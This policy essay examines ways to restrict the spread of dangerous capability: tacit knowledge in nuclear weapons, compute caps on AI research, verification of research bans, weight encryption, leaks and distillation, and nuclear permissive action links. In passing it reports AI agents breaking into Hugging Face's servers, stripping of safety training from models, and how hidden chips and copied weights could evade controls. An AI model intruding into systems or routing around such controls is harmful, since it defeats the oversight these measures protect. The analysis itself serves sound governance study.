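Tacit skill spreads more slowly, because people have to learn it by practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. The best evidence that this can hold a project back comes from nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, the world would, in an important but qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted one later would have to reinvent much of it instead of copying it.

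Their first evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes this history at length. By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of the bomb and much of the theory. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had thought that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Many of them worked on practical problems, such as how to mould high explosives without cracks or bubbles and how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

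MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them had computer programs of up to a million lines, but said that even the best left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything designers knew into a classified textbook, but gave up.

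The third kind of evidence is that other programmes struggled to copy the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, gave Moscow a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain took five years to copy the same bomb, with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still spent several years mastering implosion, the technique of squeezing the bomb's core with explosives. An American official remarked that having the instructions doesn't mean the first attempt will succeed.

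Some of these delays had little to do with skill. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce their own plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Britain changed the design partly because it thought bombers could not safely take off with a fully assembled weapon. Every programme outside the United States seems to have succeeded in its first test, which is some evidence against the view that outsiders struggle to learn the craft. The designers also had a reason to emphasise their judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists denied that tacit knowledge mattered.

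Tacit skill, unlike a published method, fades without practice and pupils. A nuclear test ban withholds some of that practice. During a voluntary pause in American testing that began in 1958, weapons designers relied more on their computer programs. One veteran recalled that the younger staff really believed their calculations once the older people had left. A test ban may be the nearest thing to a lock on knowledge, but it works very slowly. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest the skill might vanish after a gap of, say, two generations. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also counts the loss of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside the dismantling of materials and institutions.

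### How much the missing skill slows a programme

The historian Michael Aaron Dennis accepts most of this account but draws a weaker conclusion from it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, he writes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop. He also points out that manufacturers gradually build skill into equipment. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now it can buy a machine.

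Before 1991, Iraq tried to make up for its lack of expertise in nuclear weapons by buying equipment. It acquired furnaces for casting uranium, a press suited to making explosive lenses, and high-speed cameras for studying implosion, and it had plenty of computing power. After about fifteen years it still had no finished weapon design. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a lack of skilled people for much of the delay, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also forced the programme to use a harder method of producing fissile material.

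*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) poses a more serious challenge. It argues from the history of twenty countries that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs, without foreign help or controlled parts. Kemp said in *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview, that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A state still has to be able to run a research programme, which Libya and possibly Iraq could not do well.

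Kemp studied making the fuel, and MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly studied making the bomb, so their findings are compatible. Kemp's trend is probably the better guide to AI, where the tools improve every few months. A student can now train a small transformer with a few lines of code, because free software contains much of what the transformer's inventors learned by trial and error. The skill of keeping a run on 20,000 chips from going wrong is harder to build into software, and few people have had the chance to learn it. A lock that prevented such runs would also stop engineers from getting this practice, but nobody knows how quickly the skill would fade, and they could maintain part of it on smaller machines.

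Knowing that something is possible also saves a newcomer a lot of time. The Soviet Union made its modest bomb project a top priority only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved that the weapon worked. An AI company helps its competitors in the same way when it releases a model that can do something new, even if it keeps the method secret.

### Secrecy by law

Governments can forbid people to publish even what they discovered themselves. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule because the information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of a patent application that bears on national security. Scher cites both laws as precedents for restricting AI research.

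Both laws rely on people rather than machines. An official reads the patent application and issues the order. A prosecutor can charge an inventor who ignores it, but nothing prevents the inventor from emailing the design to a friend.

The best-known attempt to enforce the born secret rule came in 1979, when the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a radical magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the lawsuit drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. It also made collecting such information a libertarian cause. A 1956 report containing detailed information on hydrogen bombs had been declassified by mistake, and a student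 working for the American Civil Liberties Union found it on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

By then the government had kept the bomb's design from the public for 28 years, longer than most companies could hope to keep a secret. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had proposed the design in 1951. But the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. The law could delay publication in a magazine, but it didn't apply to physicists who worked for other governments.

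Within a country, secrecy laws can deter people who already know the method, which locks cannot do. The threat of prison works like a bond in which the researcher would forfeit her freedom. Scher informally estimates that a credible ban would cut the total effort devoted to frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate also assumes that each government enforces the ban against its own researchers, but a government that wants the research to continue will not prosecute them and may pay their salaries.

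### Do locked chips lock research?

AI researchers usually have to test their ideas on chips, so a lock on chips might slow the search for better algorithms even though it can't restrict the ideas themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, where Scher and other colleagues have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence by restricting both chips and research. A finding that control over chips isn't enough supports that proposal, so the paper's method deserves close scrutiny.

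Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two 2024 models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. The developers of both had described their training in unusual detail. He included a method only if the developers had used it or a modification it had inspired, regardless of how often other researchers cited it. All 36 concern pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training.

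For each innovation, he added up the FLOPs used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. Some papers lacked the details, and in several cases he got figures from their authors. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need little computation but a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, for example, divides the memory needed for training among many chips. Its inventors could test it without training a whole model, but they needed a large cluster. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of FLOPs.

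The table shows the examples for which Barnett gives a total. The last column is calculated for eight H100s running at their combined rated speed of 8 × 10^15 operations a second. Real experiments would take a few times longer.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments of words | 9 × 10^18 | 19 minutes |
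| AdamW | Decides how each training step changes the weights | 1.8 × 10^19 | 37 minutes |
| Transformer | Provides the overall design of the model | 4 × 10^19 | 83 minutes |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up the transformer by moving less data | 6.2 × 10^20 | 22 hours |

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on total operations, and how many under a cap on the hardware a researcher may own and use. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

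The two caps differ in strictness more than this result suggests. Scher puts the first at around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in 35 hours at their rated speed, and in a year they could perform about 250 times as much. A researcher under the hardware cap can therefore make up for a small machine by running it for longer, at least in experiments that fit on it. Enforcing the stricter cap would require a counter in the chip, like the meter in Petrie's licences.

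Research on algorithms has been getting more expensive. Excluding cases with negligible FLOPs, the computation behind a new algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips do not explain all of the growth. If the trend continues, half of the innovations in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s or more, and the median computation, again excluding the negligible cases, will be 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks that caps at those levels might slow progress. Such caps would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

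That forecast is based on how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Someone with a thousand chips has little reason to test whether eight would be enough. Barnett himself suspects that researchers ran bigger experiments partly because they had more hardware.

### What Barnett could not count

Barnett's largest omission is failed experiments. A paper normally reports the version that worked, while the abandoned ones may have used far more computation. If the real total were ten times the published one, the transformer would have taken 4 × 10^20 FLOP and still fitted under the GPT-2 cap, but FlashAttention would not have. Barnett also leaves out the earlier research each paper built on and later tests of the method at a larger scale, which matter because some innovations help large models more or less than small ones.

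His sample also omits everything that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic invented and kept secret, and these companies often run the largest experiments. It excludes methods for improving a model after pretraining, and some of the papers don't say what hardware they used. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek devised 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its model, so the list probably overstates the Chinese share.

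Other omissions make a cap look more effective than it would be. The researchers in the sample had plenty of compute and no need to save it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon the unpromising ones earlier. They might also turn to methods that need little compute to develop and suit small models. A lock on large clusters affects such methods least.

Nobody has measured whether these errors cancel out, so "about half" is a rough figure. The study makes a more convincing case that a rule leaving every laboratory with one good server would still let it do a good deal of useful research. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Governments trying to lock research by restricting chips would have to control machines as small as those in an ordinary university department, or accept that much of the research will continue.

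### Twenty-eight ways to check on researchers

If a lock on chips leaves so much research possible, governments that want to stop that research have to watch the researchers too. Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments verify a ban on certain AI research, but he doesn't say which research they should ban. He groups the measures by target, such as covert projects or declared companies. The table groups them by how they would work.

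| How it works | Number | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| A machine blocks the activity | 1 | Chips that run only approved models |
| A barrier covers part of the work | 2 | Limits on chip design software; secured workplaces without personal devices |
| Software or tests look for violations | 7 | Automated code review; monitoring of employees' devices; checks on training methods, training data, chip use and conversations with models; tests for unexplained gains in ability |
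| Informants, inspectors and officials | 15 | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known and unknown targets; interviews; search warrants; orders from leaders; lie detectors; sting operations; resident auditors; inspection of chip factories; signed attestations; registration of research plans; review before publication; education; record-keeping |
| Keeping models and methods from spreading | 3 | Not developing AI systems that can do AI research; not letting them spread; securing algorithms and data |

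Only one of the 28 is plainly a lock. Chips could block any model missing from an approved list, or any model on a forbidden one. Scher leans towards the approved list, because developers can't reliably prove that a model is unable to do a certain kind of research. The chip would also have to confirm which model it is running, which is difficult when companies keep their hardware and software secret. His closest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which he notes has a poor record. Owners of unmonitored chips could ignore the list.

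Scher regards whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as probably the best means of finding secret projects, and both already exist. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. There are also precedents for inspectors. The US nuclear regulator has stationed permanent inspectors at power plants since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, which that state cannot refuse. No member has ever requested one, so governments may be reluctant to use this power.

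Some of the software checks could help people control knowledge that a machine can't lock. A covert team might develop a better training method on a few hidden chips and then want a large cluster to make full use of it. Under the agreement Scher describes, inspectors would monitor large clusters and review the training code on them, so they might spot an unpublished method. They could then keep it off those clusters, but the team would still know the method and could use it on any hidden chips it had.

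A reviewer could also make mistakes or steal secrets. Scher suggests using automated reviewers that report only possible violations, so that inspectors don't see a company's other work. But inspectors would have to be sure that the software examined all the code and that nobody had tricked it. He also warns that governments could use such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Locks on chips carry less of this risk, because a chip licence doesn't require anyone to read a scientist's notes.

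### When the researcher is a program

Informants and inspectors are useful partly because a secret project needs experts, and there are few of them. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI research at perhaps tens of thousands, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. A government hiding a project has to recruit some of these people, explain why they have stopped publishing, and keep them from talking, since any of them might report it.

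AI companies are trying to automate this work. In June 2026 Scher wrote that humans were still important to it but that the balance was likely to shift substantially within several years. Most AI research now needs both experts and compute. He argues that "only compute is needed" once AI systems can do the research by themselves.

This would make a lock on chips more powerful. A human researcher can keep thinking after someone switches off her computer, but an AI researcher stops when its chip does. It needs electricity at every step and, if the chip has a lock, continued permission, so expertise would for the first time depend on a supply that an outsider might cut off. A rule that chips may run only approved models would then restrict the researchers themselves as well as their experiments. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive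 monitoring of people.

A program that can do research would also remove much of the delay that tacit knowledge causes. A government that now needs years to train good researchers could copy the program in minutes and run as many copies as its chips allow. A human researcher might report their employer in return for a reward or asylum for their family, but a program would not unless someone had built it to. Smaller models can run on consumer hardware, where inspectors are unlikely to find them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a group could do a lot of research on a cluster too small to attract attention.

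A lock on chips would therefore become more useful against a group whose chips are all covered, but less useful against one with a hidden supply. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any such agreement, especially if AI models capable of doing AI research exist before it takes effect. Anyone who had already copied the weights of such a model could run it on an unlocked chip without needing human experts.

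## Trained model weights before and after they are copied

An engineer can remember a training method, but she can't memorise a large model's weights, which may be a trillion numbers. The weights exist only as a file, so a developer can lock the model by keeping every copy on hardware it controls. If someone else gets a usable copy, it works as well as the original, and the developer can't stop them from using it and may not even notice that it was taken.

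### Encryption tied to particular chips

Encrypting stored model weights makes them useless to anyone without the key, and companies have encrypted stored files for decades. Protecting the weights while the model runs is harder, because methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. Some machine therefore has to hold the weights unencrypted whenever the model answers a question.

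The protected environments in modern processors, known as trusted execution environments, are meant to keep the plain weights hidden while it does so. A developer can use one to tie the weights to particular chips:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate server.
2. A chip that wants to run the model sends the server a signed report on its own identity and the software it has started.
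3. The server verifies the signature and compares the report with a list of approved chips and software.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only this chip can decrypt, and the chip loads the weights into its protected memory.

The key server controls which chips can run the model. A thief who copies only the encrypted file can't run it, because the server won't send the key to his chips.

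Nvidia has sold data-centre chips that can work this way since the H100. This protects weights better against a network intruder than against the building's owner, who could carry out the physical attacks that university teams reported in 2025. Large models run on several chips at once, so O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypting the links between chips.

Some researchers propose putting the locked model on the customer's own machine. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes DistilLock, which keeps a company's model in the protected part of the customer's device. The customer can train a smaller model on the locked model's answers without seeing its weights. The article takes designs like this as proof that current hardware can protect weights, but that is too confident for large models. It relies partly on Keyfort, a research system, to prevent anyone from cloning a running model. Keyfort's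 reported transfers between machines involved at most 16 kilobytes of stored data, and a one-terabyte model is about 60 million times as large.

Limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights is another, much simpler lock, made possible by the size of the file. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than nine days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives the security team time to notice the transfer.

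### Keys in several hands

An attacker can bribe or threaten a single keyholder, so a developer may prefer to split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose that any two of three people should be able to open the file. The designer draws a sloping line on a graph and uses the height at which it crosses the vertical axis as the key. Each person receives a different point on the line. Two people can put their points together, draw the line and read off the key. One person alone learns nothing, because lines from every possible height pass through a single point. To require k people, the designer replaces the line with the curve

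y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where s is the key and the other coefficients are random. It takes k points to determine this curve. Ordinary software can do all of this without special chips.

Splitting the decryption key among several holders controls who can open the file, but any machine that receives the whole key can read the weights. The holders would therefore have to release the key only to a protected chip.

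Two governments could use a split key for a model that neither should run without the other's consent. But the developer had the unencrypted weights while training the model and may have kept a copy. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and no inspector can prove that such a card doesn't exist. The governments would need hardware that they both trusted and that encrypted the weights from the first training step. The sealed enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose could in theory do this, but no finished version exists.

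### Chips that run only approved models

A chip could also be built to run only models on an approved list. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "model locking" among the technical parts of their pause button. This lock would be in the chip instead of the file, so it could also stop a stolen copy from running, provided the thief had no chips without the lock.

This is only a proposal, and Scher doubts the chip's ability to tell which model it is running. He also doubts the methods for making a model harmless enough for the list. Developers can filter its training data or train it to refuse certain work, but he considers both methods unreliable at present, though perhaps still somewhat useful. His comparison with digital rights management, the protection on films and music, depends on what happens after a copy escapes.

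### One copy is enough

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them.

Twenty years earlier, Biddle, England and two other Microsoft employees had explained in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2003) why this happens. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share files, including disks passed between friends. They assumed that some users will always get a widely distributed file in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users. It follows that if copy protection fails once, it fails for everyone, because other users can get the unprotected copy.

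The number of holders therefore matters a great deal. If each of n holders independently has a chance p of leaking a usable copy, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each holder independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, ten holders give a 1 per cent chance of a leak. A thousand holders give about 63 per cent, and ten thousand make a leak practically certain. Biddle and colleagues wrote about songs and films sold to millions of strangers, and expressly excluded military and industrial secrets. Weights that a developer keeps in a few data centres are closer to an industrial secret, so the argument does not show that a developer will inevitably lose them.

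Some developers have had their model weights stolen or leaked. In October 2022 intruders stole the image-generating models of NovelAI, a small American company, and the files were soon circulating online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer leaked a model that the French company Mistral had supplied for early access. Mistral's chief executive said the leaked copy carried a watermark. A watermark can identify the source of a leak if each customer's copy has a different one, but it doesn't stop anybody from running the model. Neither case involved the most valuable weights of a leading developer. Scher thinks that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

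After a leak or a deliberate release, a government can still make copies harder to find. Courts in effect closed Napster, an early music-sharing service, because it kept a central index of its users' files. A government could order Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to delete a model, and most companies would probably obey a ban on using it. But people who already had the file could keep it and pass it on privately, so Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (2026) predicts that withdrawing a model after release would have no practical effect. People can also remove the original model's safeguards. Hugging Face already offered thousands of altered versions without them in 2025, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

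### What copy protection achieved

Digital rights management usually combines an encrypted file with a licence stating what the buyer may do with it. Its record was poor by 2003. Biddle and colleagues found that such systems typically went unbroken for months to years, but mostly protected things that few people wanted or that were available unprotected elsewhere. The encryption on DVDs failed soon after home computers became able to store and send films. The program that removed it spread on websites and T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such a program. Every software copy-protection system in use by 2003 had also failed.

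The DVD still made the film industry a lot of money. Most customers bought or rented discs because that was cheap and easy, and Biddle and colleagues advised sellers to compete on convenience and price instead of adding security. They also identified conditions under which weak protection works. If people share files only within small, isolated groups, each group has to break the protection for itself. Large files spread slowly, and few people in 2003 would spend days downloading a film that they could rent for a few dollars. Pay-television broadcasters changed their encryption keys every few seconds, so a stolen key was of little use unless the thief could pass it on at once.

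Even a short delay can be worth paying for. Computer game publishers buy copy protection that they expect someone to defeat, because a game earns much of its money in its first weeks. Weights also lose value quickly as better models appear, so a lock that kept them from rivals for six months might achieve most of what their owner wanted.

This history supports Scher's pessimism about chips in the hands of hostile owners, who would have the same access to their hardware as the owner of a DVD player, and far more money. It is less relevant to a developer guarding a file in its own data centre. File size is also less of an obstacle to copying than it once was, because a fast connection can send a terabyte in hours.

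### Four months behind

Many developers give away their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models without asking the developer. Chinese companies publish nearly all of the up-to-date ones, according to Transpacifica. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly since October 2025, for which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of around three months.

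The comparison is less certain for individual models. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored about 159. But Epoch's margins of error for the two scores overlap.

Other measurements suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch's index, the lag is closer to eight months. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, adds that standard tests leave out the programming tools that the models were trained to use. In cybersecurity, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The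 Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

All of these estimates are under a year, so even a developer that guards its weights perfectly can't expect to keep a given level of ability to itself for long. Others will train models that match it, and some will publish the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. This is a little like recording a protected television programme as it appears on the screen, which Biddle and colleagues said anyone could do with a $100 computer card. The recording is nearly the same as the programme, but a distilled model is an imitation that may be worse than the original, and its developer still has to pay for training.

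Encryption cannot prevent distillation, because customers have to be able to read the answers. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either. A million answers of a thousand words each take up about 6 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of a one-terabyte model. The provider can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts behind them, as with any other cloud service.

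xAI's admission that it distilled OpenAI's models is unusual. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing so in breach of its terms, and Anthropic has accused Chinese firms too, but accusations don't reveal how much of a competitor's progress came from copying. The companies also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* describes a letter from nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI, that treats it as ordinary craft and not theft. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that fear of distillation is part of the reason leading American developers keep even their older models closed. If they published the weights, they could no longer limit how many questions a competitor asked.

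### How many chips a copied model needs

A copied file does nothing without hardware to run it, so a lock on chips might make up for the loss of control over the weights. How much it helps depends on how many chips the model needs. The weights have to fit into the chips' memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. For a model with P parameters stored at b bits each, the number of chips is

P × b / (8 × 80 × 10⁹),

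rounded up. A trillion parameters at 8 bits fill 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, which takes 13 chips. Developers can also store each parameter at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality, and the same model then fits on 7 chips. The table adds a small open-weight model from Google and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Tunguz, an investor who follows the field.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | 80 GB chips | Eight-chip servers |
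|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 4 | 15.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| One trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 1 |
| One trillion parameters | 8 | 1 TB | 13 | 2 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 4 | 1.4 TB | 18 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 8 | 2.8 TB | 35 | 5 |

Each conversation also needs memory, so a real installation would be somewhat larger. Even so, the biggest model in the table needs only five servers, which draw about 50 kilowatts and would fit in an office building. The smallest can run on a good gaming graphics card. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading models within a year.

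Someone who can wait longer for answers may not need AI chips to run a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a test of DeepSeek models in which a graphics processor was on average 12 times as fast as an ordinary processor, so a user with only ordinary processors would wait about 12 times as long for each answer.

Running thousands of copies takes more hardware, but less than multiplying the table's figures by a thousand would suggest, because one set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once. If it serves 50, and the model has a trillion parameters at 8 bits, a thousand AI workers need 20 sets of weights and 260 chips, about a third of the American threshold for remote access. A million workers need 260,000 chips and more than 300 megawatts before cooling. A lock on large clusters could prevent anyone from running that many. An owner of unlocked chips would also have trouble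 buying enough of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The lock on chips therefore works against projects that need to run a model on a national scale, such as automating a large part of an economy, but it does little to stop a small group that needs only one copy. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a criminal gang could afford.

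### The case against restricting weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, published in April 2026, argues that restricting access to weights may make the world less safe. According to a study it cites, only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer graphics processors. Elsewhere, people who want advanced AI have to download a finished model or send their data abroad. If governments block the downloads and offer nothing in return, the paper predicts that people will turn to informal copies, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western rules, where authorities see less of what they do. It also argues that closed models aren't much safer, since researchers undid the safety training of one of OpenAI's closed models for less than 20 cents. It favours leaving weights open and building the controls into chips.

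The evidence for this displacement is indirect. The article cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Neither shows what people do when they can't download weights. The comparison with closed models also leaves out what happens after someone misuses them. Anthropic banned the accounts of people it found had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can't cut off access to weights that someone has already downloaded. The article recommends chip controls, but says they would not cover most existing chips.

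The best reason for restricting some releases is that they can't be undone, while a developer that waits can still publish later. AISI calls the risk from publishing the weights of a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". It also points out that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. During those months, people with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, a restriction can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that limits can reduce real risks where a model has extreme capabilities, so the disagreement is mainly about ordinary models.

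Defenders sometimes need open weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified the work as an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Developers of closed models could meet part of the defenders' need by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer safeguards, but a defender in a country on bad terms with the United States might not get one.

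A delay also leaves countries dependent on foreign suppliers, who can cut them off. The Manhattan Institute suggests a compromise. American developers would publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests, and in return the law would let them cooperate against theft and distillation. This would keep the newest weights locked for a time and still give other countries models to build on.

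No government can hold back open weights on its own. If the US government stopped American companies from publishing weights, users could still download Chinese models, which lead the field. Transpacifica cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM. Two of Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

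## Physical force: weapons with locks, and violence against the lock

A government that can't lock a copied file can still arrest the people who use it or bomb the building where it runs. Force itself can be locked in part, because using it takes weapons and people, and some weapons have locks that their holders can't easily open. An attacker with enough force can still break a lock.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. An army that takes a hill or a thief who carries off a safe uses brute force, which works whether or not the other side cooperates. Someone who coerces others threatens to hurt them unless they give him what he wants. A thief who needs the safe's combination has to coerce the owner, because only the owner can supply it. Schelling pointed out that the power to hurt works best while it is still a threat, because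 a victim who has already lost everything he wanted to protect has no more reason to give in.

A lock on a weapon removes one means of violence but rarely the last one, because hurting people takes so little equipment. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that even the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others. Nobody can lock violence in general, but many weapons can be locked, including the most destructive ones.

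### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States developed PALs largely because it kept nuclear weapons at its allies' air bases. Around 1960, inspectors found planes on runways in Germany and Turkey with live American bombs on board and German or Turkish pilots in the cockpits. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission, Harold Agnew, a physicist with the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

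In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. Over the following decades engineers made them harder to get around:

1. The earliest were mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the space into which the nuclear material had to move, and others broke a circuit or closed off the controls.
2. Next came electromechanical switches with a four-digit code. Engineers buried them inside the weapon, where they interrupted the circuits that prepare it for firing. An attacker would have had to take the bomb apart and put it back together to get past the switch.
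3. Later models took six digits and locked up after too many wrong codes. Some also accepted a code that disabled the weapon.
4. The most recent take twelve digits. Designers have also wrapped newer weapons, or their PALs, in a protective skin. If someone cuts through it, the weapon damages itself so badly that it has to go back to the factory.

According to some accounts, recent PALs encrypt the data that control the firing. In the usual design, explosives all around a core must go off within about a ten-millionth of a second of each other to squeeze it evenly. A thief who set them off without the timing data would probably cause an ordinary explosion that scattered plutonium. The details are secret, and public sources confirm that PALs use cryptography but not that they encrypt the timing data.

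Even a sound PAL is useless if its keyholders don't want the lock. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American missile force, worried that codes might not reach its crews in a war. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that it had therefore set the codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them there until 1977. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) objects that Blair confused PALs with separate "use control systems", and the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile.

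PALs suit a single chain of command because one government owns the weapons, sets the codes and employs the guards. A thief or a rebellious officer has to defeat the lock before loyal troops arrive, so the lock only has to hold for hours or days. If the weapon destroys its own electronics, the government loses one warhead, which it can rebuild. A foreign government has good reason to refuse the same device. When American officials considered offering PAL technology to Pakistan, the Pakistanis worried that it would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

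### Ukraine's warheads

Between 1991 and 1994, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory while Russia held the codes for them. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* counts 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 long-range missiles and 44 strategic bombers in Ukraine at independence, as well as thousands of smaller tactical weapons, which Russia removed by mid-1992. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ukraine at first announced that it intended to gain operational control of the strategic weapons.

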